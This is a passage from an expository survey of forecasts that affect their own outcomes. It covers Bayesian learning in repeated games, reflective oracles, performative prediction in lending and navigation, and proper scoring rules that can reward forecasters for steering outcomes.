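Experiments can also give wrong estimates when rivals run them at the same time. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who regularly vary their prices to estimate demand but may not see all their rivals' prices. If the sellers' experiments are correlated, for instance because they use the same pricing software, each seller attributes to its own price some of the effect that its rivals' prices had on its sales.

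Suppose each of two sellers sells

12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

If a seller raises its price by 1 while its rival's price stays the same, it loses two sales. If both always raise their prices together, each loses only one sale and concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. A seller trying to maximise its revenue will then raise its price. Sellers that experiment with their prices independently settle at the Nash price of 4, but sellers whose experiments match perfectly settle at 6, the price they would choose if they colluded, even though neither intends to.

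Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the Nash level if sellers see all their rivals' prices or if unseen rivals experiment independently. They also show that correlated experiments do not always raise prices. When smaller sellers can all see one major seller's prices, prices can end up below the Nash level.

### Choosing among self-confirming forecasts

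Players can sometimes correct an untested belief by reasoning about what their opponents want. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) narrow the set of equilibria by assuming that players use information about their opponents' payoffs. In the redistribution example, a government that knows the citizen's payoffs can work out that low redistribution would lead to investment without trying it. In *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Kamada extend this approach to players who see only part of what happens.

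This reasoning becomes less reliable over many moves. If an opponent does something unexpected, a player may begin to doubt its beliefs about the opponent's payoffs, which it needs to predict later moves. An ascending auction can run for more than a hundred rounds, so a bidder may need to reason many rounds ahead to predict how rivals would respond if it entered.

Bidders can also adopt a common rule for calculating the forecast. The averaging method of Pacaud and colleagues always starts from prices of zero. If it converges as they conjecture, all bidders who use it with the same information get the same forecast without communicating. But the rule coordinates only the bidders who use it. In the earlier example with uncertain values, two methods gave forecast totals of about 18 and 16. If bidder 2 valued the pair at 17, it would stay out with the forecast of 18 and compete with the forecast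 of 16.

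## Players who learn to predict one another

Players who meet only once have to find a forecast by reasoning or by following a shared rule. If the same players meet repeatedly, they can also learn from what the others do. Each player's forecasts might then improve until they are correct, without anyone calculating a self-confirming forecast. But because the other players are learning too, a player's own behaviour affects the behaviour it is trying to predict.

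### A grain of truth

The main positive result comes from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), which studies games that the same players repeat forever, seeing one another's actions after each round. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, chooses a best response to those beliefs, and then updates them by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards strategies that made the observed actions more likely.

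The result depends on a condition called a grain of truth. In its simplest form, each player must initially assign some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players then learn to predict future play accurately and that their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows how quickly a small weight can grow. Two players show heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose player 1 is 99% sure that player 2 tosses a fair coin each round, and gives a weight of 1% to the possibility that player 2 always shows heads. After ten heads in a row, that weight rises to 91%. If it had started at one in a million, 24 heads in a row would have raised it to 94%.

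Once every player predicts the others correctly and responds as well as it can, play is close to equilibrium. Players may still be wrong about how the others would respond to choices that nobody makes, but Kalai and Lehrer show that some approximate Nash equilibrium produces almost the same play. But Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that the condition does not guarantee approximate equilibrium play if the number of rounds is large but finite.

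Players can meet the condition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives a player's payoff in each round.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Each gives some weight to every possible round, including "never". A player's best response is a strategy of the same type. After any defection, it expects the other player to keep defecting, so it should defect too. Before that, it only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Each player therefore uses a strategy that the other considered possible.

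With a wider range of strategies, the condition is much harder to meet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why players can't just add the missing strategies. Suppose player 1's best response is not on the list of strategies that player 2 considers possible. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's best response to one that isn't on player 1's list. Adding that one may change player 1's best response, and so on. The lists have to form a fixed point, in which each player's best response to their own beliefs is already on the other player's list.

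Including every possible strategy doesn't work either. For any method of predicting an opponent's next action, some strategy always takes the action with the lower predicted probability.

### When prediction conflicts with best response

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many games no suitable lists exist that also meet a condition called neutrality. Without such a condition, each list could contain just one equilibrium strategy, and the players would have nothing to learn. A neutral list doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it treats players and actions alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains simple variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If it contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a non-random one that takes only actions the first might have taken. The set of all strategies that a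 finite computer program can carry out is an example of a neutral list.

For the players to learn their way to equilibrium, each must be able to learn to predict any strategy on the other's list, and each must have a best response on its own list. Nachbar proves that no beliefs meet both conditions in matching pennies, however patient the players are. The same holds in any two-player game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than the alternatives), provided the players care little enough about later rounds.

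The argument for matching pennies runs as follows:

1. Take any strategy for player 1 that doesn't randomise. Player 2 has a strategy that always shows the opposite coin, so player 1 loses every round.
2. Neutrality puts such a strategy on player 2's list.
3. If player 1 could learn to predict it, player 1 would eventually foresee each loss and change coins. The original strategy is therefore not a best response.
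4. Randomising doesn't help. A randomising strategy is a best response only if every definite strategy it might produce is one too, and neutrality puts at least one of those on player 1's list.

The best responses therefore lie outside the lists, and each player ends up with a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use.

In a working version of the article, Nachbar (1996) gives an example with only three strategies on each list: toss a fair coin every round, always show heads, and always show tails. Suppose player 1 opens with heads and player 2 with tails. Player 1 now believes that player 2 either always shows tails or tosses a coin, so it switches to tails for good. Player 2 believes that player 1 either always shows heads or tosses a coin, so it sticks with tails, and player 1 wins the second round.

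Player 2 has now seen both heads and tails, so coin tossing is the only explanation left on its list. Against a fair coin, every choice is equally good, so it has no reason to stop showing tails. It could lose a thousand rounds in a row and still forecast a 50% chance of heads.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players don't need to be able to predict every strategy on a list, only the play that results when everyone chooses best responses. This helps in many coordination games, where both players gain from choosing compatible actions. An opponent who always thwarted a player in such a game would also be worse off, so a rational opponent wouldn't do this, and the player doesn't need to be able to predict that strategy. The reply fails in matching pennies because one player's loss is the other's gain.

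### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Nachbar restricts what players can believe. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) drop that restriction and let players use any method of learning from past actions. They instead assume that each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs.

Before the first round, a small random amount is added to or subtracted from each payoff. The amounts can take any value in a narrow range and stay the same in every round. Each player knows only its own payoffs. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between its forecast and the other's true probability of each action shrinks to zero. A player that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin is predictable in this sense, since its opponent only has to forecast 50% for each.

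Foster and Young prove that in matching pennies, if the uncertainty is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other and play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If player 1 is sure to show tails and player 2 predicts it, player 2 will show heads. If player 1 predicts that, it will switch to heads, making player 2's prediction wrong. The same problem arises with any definite choice, so both players can forecast well only if they randomise.

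But a rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value. Suppose player 1 gets 1.04 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and write q for its forecast probability that player 2 will show heads:

expected gain from heads = 1.04q − (1 − q) = 2.04q − 1

expected gain from tails = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

The two are equal only if q is 2/4.04, or about 49.505%. Player 1 always shows tails at a forecast of 49.5% and always shows heads at 49.6%.

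A player's forecast can depend only on the actions seen so far and the player's initial beliefs. The randomly drawn payoffs affect which actions the players take, but not what a player would forecast after any given history. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so there are only finitely many possible forecasts, and they are the same whatever the payoffs. The probability that the payoffs make a player exactly indifferent between actions under any of these forecasts is therefore zero.

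Players who care about the future might follow more elaborate patterns, and Foster and Young need a longer argument to rule these out. Either player can secure about zero per round by tossing a fair coin, and the two players' gains always add up to about zero, so neither can expect to gain much if both forecast well. But if one player's next move were predictable, the other could win about 1 immediately and toss a coin from then on. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero.

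This is consistent with the earlier finding that uncertainty about bidders' values can help a self-confirming forecast to exist, because the forecasts have to match different things. In the two-good auction with uncertain values, the forecast implied that bidder 2 would enter about 70% of the time, which was right on average over its possible values, although a bidder 2 with a given value either enters or stays out. Foster and Young require a correct forecast of the particular opponent a player faces. They note that forecasts can be correct on average over all the opponents a player might face and still be wrong for almost every one of them.

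The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Foster and Young extend it to some other games. If the payoff errors are normally distributed, they can be large enough that players in any finite game have some chance of failing to learn, although that chance may be very small.

### Calibrated forecasts and correlated equilibrium

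One response is to require only that forecasts be calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. This is a much weaker requirement than predicting each round well. If a player strictly alternates between heads and tails, a constant forecast of 50% for heads is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern.

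Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997 that calibration is enough for play to approach correlated equilibrium. This can be defined using an imaginary mediator who picks a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player its part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, which also requires players to randomise independently of one another.

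Suppose two bidders each want one of two goods, and each good is worth 10 to either of them. Each bidder bids 10 on one good in a second-price sealed-bid auction. If they choose different goods, each pays nothing and gains 10. If they choose the same good, the winner pays 10 and neither gains. A mediator could toss a coin to decide who bids on which good. Neither bidder would want to disobey, and each would gain 10. If each bidder instead tossed its own coin, which is a Nash equilibrium, they would choose the same good half the time and each gain 5 on average.

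Players who meet repeatedly do not need a mediator. If bidder 1 was responding to its forecasts, then whenever it chose good 1, it must have put the chance that bidder 2 would choose good 2 at 50% or more. If those forecasts were calibrated, bidder 2 did choose good 2 in at least half of those rounds, so good 1 was the right choice against bidder 2's average behaviour in them. The same reasoning applies to every action of every player, so their choices meet the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

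A forecaster needs some randomness to be calibrated against every possible opponent, because an opponent that could work out each forecast in advance could always do the opposite. Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore chooses its forecasts partly at random, as does Perdomo's method for public forecasts.

Foster and Vohra show that for every correlated equilibrium, some calibrated forecasting method leads to it, so calibration alone does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Foster and Young's result also still holds for calibrated players. The only correlated equilibrium of standard matching pennies is for both players to toss fair coins, so calibrated players will see each of the four outcomes about a quarter of the time. But in any single round, a player may be certain to show heads while its opponent forecasts 50%.

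Forecasting from past frequencies alone is less reliable. Fictitious play does this by having each player assume that the other chooses each action with a fixed probability. It produces the right long-run frequencies in matching pennies. In some other games, as Nachbar notes, play follows cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst but that the players never detect.

### Reflective oracles

Another reply is to accept the demand for a grain of truth and look for a set of strategies that satisfies it. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes, because each run contains a run of the other. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed avoiding this by letting programs consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle.

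A question takes the form "Is the probability that this program outputs heads more than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program could query an oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output heads, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly 50%, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. This removes the contradiction, much as random entry by bidder 2 produced a correct forecast in the two-good auction.

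A player can choose between two actions by asking the oracle which has the higher expected value. The oracle returns the better action, or may return either at random if their values are equal, and the player follows its answer. This allows rational players to randomise in matching pennies without preferring to do so.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea in 2016 to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses at each of its answers that eventually settles on the correct one, although nobody can tell from the guesses alone when this has happened.

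Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. If the players know the game, repeat it forever, and each start with suitable beliefs over the whole set, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The result also extends to players who don't know the game. They use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1.

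The construction does not contradict the negative results, because it falls outside the cases they cover. Nachbar's result requires the lists to include deterministic versions of randomising strategies, whereas the oracle's set may leave out the deterministic versions of a best response. Foster and Young's theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Payoffs that a program can calculate are such an exception, because there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers.

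The main drawback is that all the players must share the same oracle. More than one oracle may exist, and the choice between them determines in advance how the players' beliefs about one another fit together. The players therefore start with some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain.

### Agents that also predict themselves

In most of this work, a player predicts the other players and treats its own choice as separate from those predictions. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

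This can change what the agent considers its best choice. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs given earlier, and believes that the other agent will make the same choice as it does with probability q:

expected payoff from cooperating = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

expected payoff from defecting = 2 × (1 − q) = 2 − 2q

Cooperating looks better if q is above 75%. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself would therefore cooperate, because the copy would always make the same choice. Under standard game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's choice and defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the copy does. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct. Meulemans and colleagues defend the reasoning that leads to cooperation for agents that are part of the world they predict.

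They define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts as well as possible given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come to play an approximate version of this equilibrium. They also prove that, as an alternative to reflective oracles, there is a prediction method that can make consistent predictions about a world containing other agents that use the same method.

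Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, turned these ideas into a practical training method. Each agent has a small neural network that predicts its observations, its rewards and its own next action. The agent simulates the next 15 rounds with the network to estimate the return from each action, then acts at random with probabilities that follow this rule:

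probability of an action ∝ (predicted probability of taking it) × exp(β × estimated return)

The number β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher returns. After many games, the researchers retrain the network on the results. The network's predictions affect the agent's actions, which produce the data for the next round of training.

Weis and colleagues call a stable point of this loop a predictive equilibrium. At that point, each agent's network predicts the games that result when all the agents act on their networks, and no other setting of the network would predict them better. This resembles a self-confirming forecast, except that the forecast includes the forecaster's own actions and only has to be the best the network can produce.

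They prove that two versions of the equilibrium exist, under assumptions about continuity and bounded parameters. In the local version, to a first approximation, no small adjustment to a network would improve its predictions. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In the mixed version, each agent's predictions are an average over many possible networks. An exact equilibrium with a single network per agent may not exist, because the best setting of a network can jump when the data change slightly. None of the proofs shows that training reaches an equilibrium.

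If the networks predict the resulting games perfectly, a predictive equilibrium is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. This is a weak guarantee, because it allows an agent to hold any belief about actions it never takes. The proof assumes that the agent expects the worst possible result from those actions. The rule for choosing actions has a similar weakness, because it gives zero probability to any action the agent predicts it will never take, however profitable that action might be.

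The experiments tested whether agents learn to cooperate in 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out from the play which kind it faced. These agents learned to cooperate with one another. Agents ended up defecting when the researchers told them who their opponent was or trained them only against other learning agents.

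Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to a sequence of steps. An agent that plays varied opponents learns to adapt during a game. Its adaptability lets an opponent exploit it by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that have learned this kind of exploitation meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The experiments did not measure how close the agents came to a predictive equilibrium. In the main experiment, a standard learning method without self-prediction also led to cooperation, so self-prediction was not necessary for it. The prisoner's dilemma is an easier test of mutual prediction than matching pennies, because cooperating players have no reason to hide what they will do next.

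## Published forecasts and the people who respond to them

A navigation service, a bank or a health agency issues forecasts to a whole population that acts on them, whereas bidders in an auction forecast one another. Each driver has little effect on traffic, so a navigation service can treat the drivers' combined reaction as a forecast map and ask which forecast to publish.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues started the field of performative prediction with their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had asked whether a correct public forecast exists. Perdomo and colleagues ask what happens when a forecaster repeatedly refits a model to data that the model has changed. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers. When there is only one quantity to forecast, θ can be the forecast itself.

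### Stable and optimal forecasts

A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have had a smaller average error on the outcomes it causes. It is optimal if no other forecast would have a smaller average error on the outcomes that the other forecast would cause. Write E(φ, θ) for the average error of forecast φ on the outcomes that θ causes:

θ is stable if E(θ, θ) ≤ E(φ, θ) for every φ

θ is optimal if E(θ, θ) ≤ E(φ, φ) for every φ

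If a forecast is a single number scored by squared error, the best forecast for a given set of outcomes is their mean, so a stable forecast is the same as a self-confirming one.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ. The same mathematics can describe a loan. Suppose half of a bank's customers are safe and half are risky. The bank forecasts that a safe customer will repay with probability 0.5 + θ and a risky one with probability 0.5 − θ. As in the earlier bank example, the interest rate depends on the forecast and affects repayment. With made-up numbers, the true probabilities are

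safe customer: 0.7 + 0.2θ

risky customer: 0.3 − 0.2θ

| | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast for a safe customer | 75% | 83.3% |
| True probability for a safe customer | 75% | 76.7% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points for each type of customer. It still has the smaller average error because it pushes the two types' probabilities further apart, closer to 0 and 1, where outcomes are easier to predict.

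The optimal forecast corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a choice knowing how everyone else will react. A forecaster who settles for a stable forecast treats outcomes as given, much as a price-taking bidder treats prices.

Stable forecasts are also easier to recognise than optimal ones. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a forecaster can check that a forecast is stable by publishing it and examining the results. To confirm that it is optimal, the forecaster would have to know what every alternative forecast would have caused.

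### When repeated correction converges

Suppose the mean outcome is a + bθ when the forecast is θ. The self-confirming forecast is then a / (1 − b). If the forecaster keeps publishing the latest mean outcome as the next forecast, each correction multiplies the distance from the self-confirming forecast by b:

next distance = b × current distance

The forecasts therefore converge from any starting point if b is between −1 and 1. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, a forecaster who starts at 0 publishes 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on, approaching 1/3. In the first election example b was −0.4, so each correction overshoots, but the forecasts still settle at 42.9%. b was −1 when forecasts of 45% and 55% produced each other, and about −2.15 in the auction with uncertain values, where the search moved away from the self-confirming total.

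A forecaster can also move the forecast only a fraction s of the way to the latest result, so that each step multiplies the distance by 1 − s(1 − b). With b = −2.15 and s = 0.5, the multiplier is about −0.58 and the forecasts converge. Smaller steps can therefore help when people react strongly against the forecast. They do not help when b is above 1, meaning that people follow the forecast so strongly that the outcome moves further than the forecast did, because the multiplier is then above 1 for every positive s.

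For models with many adjustable numbers, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. β limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the error function's minimum curvature. When a forecaster predicts a single number and measures squared error, β and γ are equal. The condition then requires outcomes to move less than the forecast does, which matches the range from −1 to 1 for b.

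The curvature condition matters even when the forecast has only a tiny influence on the outcome. In a counterexample from the same article, the forecaster chooses θ from −1 to 1, the outcome y is a small positive multiple of θ, and the error is proportional to yθ. If y is positive, the best choice is −1. That makes y negative, so the best choice becomes 1, and the forecaster alternates between the two forever. The only stable choice is 0, and the forecaster reaches it only by starting there.

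Convergence can also be slow. Shrinking the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 8 corrections when b is 0.4 but 688 when b is 0.99.

A stable model is close to the optimal one if the influence is weak or the curvature is strong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two models is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε measures the influence, γ measures the curvature, and L limits how quickly the error changes with the data. Searching for the optimal model directly can be much harder, because the error may have several low points once the forecaster accounts for its own influence.

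### How hard stable forecasts are to find

If repeated correction fails for a single number, other methods still work. For example, when the forecast map has no jumps, the forecaster can keep halving the interval in which the outcome goes from above the forecast to below it. There is no such shortcut for a model with many numbers.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, write ρ for εβ/γ, so that refitting converges when ρ is below 1. They prove that the problem becomes hard almost as soon as ρ passes 1. Finding an approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete, which means that it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a task for which nobody knows a fast method. This is true even if the forecaster minimises squared error and the outcomes respond linearly to the model, provided that each of the model's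 numbers has to stay between fixed limits. (Without those limits, the forecaster could simply solve a set of linear equations.)

The proof hides a hard problem inside the population's response. Take any function T whose fixed point is hard to find, and suppose the outcome lies a small fraction λ of the way from the model to T(θ):

outcome = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

The model confirms itself only if T(θ) = θ, so finding a stable model solves the hard problem. With a small λ, the outcome follows the model almost one for one and ρ barely exceeds 1. But a small λ also shrinks the errors, so the forecaster needs a correspondingly precise answer. Efficient methods exist when ρ is close enough to 1 for the required precision.

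Anagnostides and colleagues also show that a forecaster that can learn only by trial may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters in its model, however it chooses them. In each trial, the forecaster publishes a model and finds out which model would have been best for the resulting data.

All of this assumes that the data respond smoothly, which they often don't. Schools may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin in which the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff. With such jumps, a stable model may not exist.

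Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among past models, much like Perdomo's method for public forecasts. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a smaller average error on the data the mixture produces. The forecaster builds it using a learning method with low regret, which is the total error of the models published so far minus the total error of the best single model on the same data. After T rounds, an equal mixture of the published models is within regret/T of being stable, apart from sampling noise. This holds however people respond, because each round's data reflect the response to that round's model.

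The table shows how quickly the remaining instability can shrink with the number of rounds. The rates leave out slowly growing logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, curved error and weak influence (ρ below 1) | 1/T | 1/T |
| Smooth, curved error and stronger influence (ρ clearly above 1) | PPAD-complete | 1/T |
| Squared error, any response | May not exist | 1/T |
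| Any convex error, any response | May not exist | 1/√T |

If an outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 when the forecast is higher, no single forecast is stable. A forecaster who starts at 0 and then publishes the average of past outcomes gives the forecasts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, while the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. The later forecasts are close to 0.5, so each is wrong by about 0.5, but no fixed forecast would do better on evenly split outcomes.

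Pacaud and colleagues used the same averaging rule for auction prices, so the theorem applies to their forecasts even when the limit is not self-confirming. A past forecast picked at random would have about as small an average squared error as any fixed forecast judged on the same prices, though a bidder who acted on it could still lose money.

### Several forecasters at once

When several forecasters influence the same population, their forecasts may be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. Suppose two banks lend to the same customers, and each bank's mean outcome is a constant plus 0.6 times its own forecast and 0.5 times the other bank's. If one bank kept its forecast fixed, the other's corrections would converge. But if both start 1 too high and correct at the same time, both are 1.1 too high in the next round, then 1.21, and so on.

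Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, put these influences in a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the most that forecaster i's best model can move per unit of change in forecaster j's model. Repeated correction converges to a unique set of stable models if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. This radius, the factor by which repeated use of the matrix multiplies errors per round in the long run, is 1.1 for the two banks.

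Whether the corrections converge depends on who influences whom as well as on how strongly. Suppose four forecasters form a ring and each responds only to the one before, with a strength of 0.8. An error that has gone once round the ring is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its original size. The spectral radius is 0.8, so the corrections converge. An earlier test combined the influences into a single number, 1.6 in this example, and could not establish convergence.

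Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases above the threshold in which no learning method does well at first. The stable forecasts lie far to one side or far to the other, and the observations are too noisy to show which side it is without a lot of data. Until the forecasters have enough data, their expected excess error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This period is longer when the spectral radius is closer to 1, and sharing observations would not end it.

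Some systems above the threshold may still be learnable. The matrix omits the direction of each influence, so it may not show when two influences cancel out. Its entries are also hard to measure, since a recession, for example, may change two banks' forecasts without either influencing the other.

### Paying for accuracy

The forecasters discussed so far refit their models to whatever data appear. A forecaster paid for accuracy has a reason to consider how the forecast changes the data, and may therefore prefer an optimal forecast to a stable one.

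Payments for forecasts usually follow a proper scoring rule, under which an expert who cannot influence the outcome does best on average by reporting their true belief. Squared error is one such rule. If the expert reports p and the event has probability q,

expected penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero if the report is correct. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and an expert without influence cannot change it.

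Now suppose that the report changes the probability, with q = 0.2 + 0.4p. The expected penalty simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p².

| Report | Resulting probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.202 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.400 |

Only a report of 1/3 matches the probability it produces, but the expert prefers to report 0. That report is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but it also makes the event rarer and so more predictable, which reduces the penalty's second term from 0.222 to 0.16.

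Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward such manipulation and proposed simple rules that avoid it in a model with audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), who were partly interested in proposals for AI systems that only make predictions, extend the result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which exactly one report is self-confirming, meaning it would be accurate once published, but the expert prefers a different one. If the population's response to the forecast is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range, the best report is almost never self-confirming, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

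This follows from the formula. A small departure from an honest report adds to the first term only in proportion to the square of the departure, but it changes the second term in direct proportion to the departure. In one of the two directions that second change is a gain, so honesty is best only in special cases, for example when the honest forecast is exactly 50%.

When there are two outcomes and the expert is scored by squared error, the error in the expert's best report is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the report of 0 has the largest error the bound allows. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The distance between the reported and actual probabilities, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, averaged 0.10.

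### Two outcomes and more than two

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided that there is a known limit on the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules. One version pays

e^(Kp) × (1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens

e^(Kp) × (1 − Kp) if it does not

The error in the expert's best report is then the strength of the influence divided by K. With an influence of 0.4 and K = 40, the error is 0.01. In the example, the expert reports 35%, and the event's probability is 34%.

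The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 40, a small misreport lowers the expert's expected score nearly 800 times as much if the true probability is two-thirds as it does if the probability is one-half. An expert would have little reason to take care over forecasts near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper scoring rule with such small errors has this problem, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

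With three or more outcomes, even this solution is unavailable. For any given limit on the forecast's influence, some error remains possible under every proper scoring rule. When the influence is weak, this unavoidable error is at least proportional to it.

Scoring rules also lead the expert to prefer some self-confirming forecasts to others. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all confirm themselves. Their expected penalties under squared error are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the expert is indifferent between a forecast that makes a run unlikely and one that makes it very likely. The exponential rule above would give the highest score to the 90% forecast.

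One way to avoid these incentives is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. The forecaster can be scored with a strictly proper scoring rule and treat the latest outcomes as fixed when it chooses its next forecast. If its forecasts then converge, they converge to a self-confirming forecast. The forecaster has no preference among self-confirming forecasts, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank-run example, repeated correction takes a forecast of 59% to 10% and a forecast of 61% to 90%. A prediction market also gives nearly self-confirming forecasts if each trader has little weight, because no trader gains much by steering the outcome.

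### Forecasts that depend on what people do

A forecaster can sometimes stop a forecast from affecting its own accuracy by making it conditional, with a separate prediction for each way that people might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose many cases are certain without social distancing, distancing always prevents them, and a government imposes it if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Any single forecast is wrong, because one above 50% prevents the cases and a lower one allows them. The forecaster can instead predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions are correct whatever the government does.

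A conditional forecast works only if the forecaster and whoever checks the forecast observe everything through which it affects the outcome. If people also stay at home because they read the forecast, the number of cases without official distancing still depends on what the forecaster said, so the forecast has to be conditional on people's behaviour too. Hidden common causes can also mislead the forecaster, as when a new variant both prompts the government to act and raises the number of cases, which would make distancing look less effective than it is. Boeken and colleagues prove that when the forecaster knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the observed variables fully separate the forecast from the outcome.

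Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a partial success in lending, where a bank can forecast default separately for each interest rate. This accounts for the effect of the rate it charges, but the forecasts may still go wrong if customers change their payment habits to get a better score. The auction price forecasts were similarly conditional on the bidder's own choice, with a separate forecast for each number of goods.

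A forecaster can score worse by reporting a correct conditional forecast than by reporting a false one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which can be restated with a doctor who chooses the treatment with the higher forecast chance of success. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time. The forecaster's penalty is the squared error of the forecast for the treatment the doctor uses.

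| | Honest forecasts | False forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for treatment A | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for treatment B | 25% | 25% |
| Doctor's choice | A | B |
| True chance of success | 50% | 25% |
| Forecaster's expected penalty | 0.25 | 0.19 |

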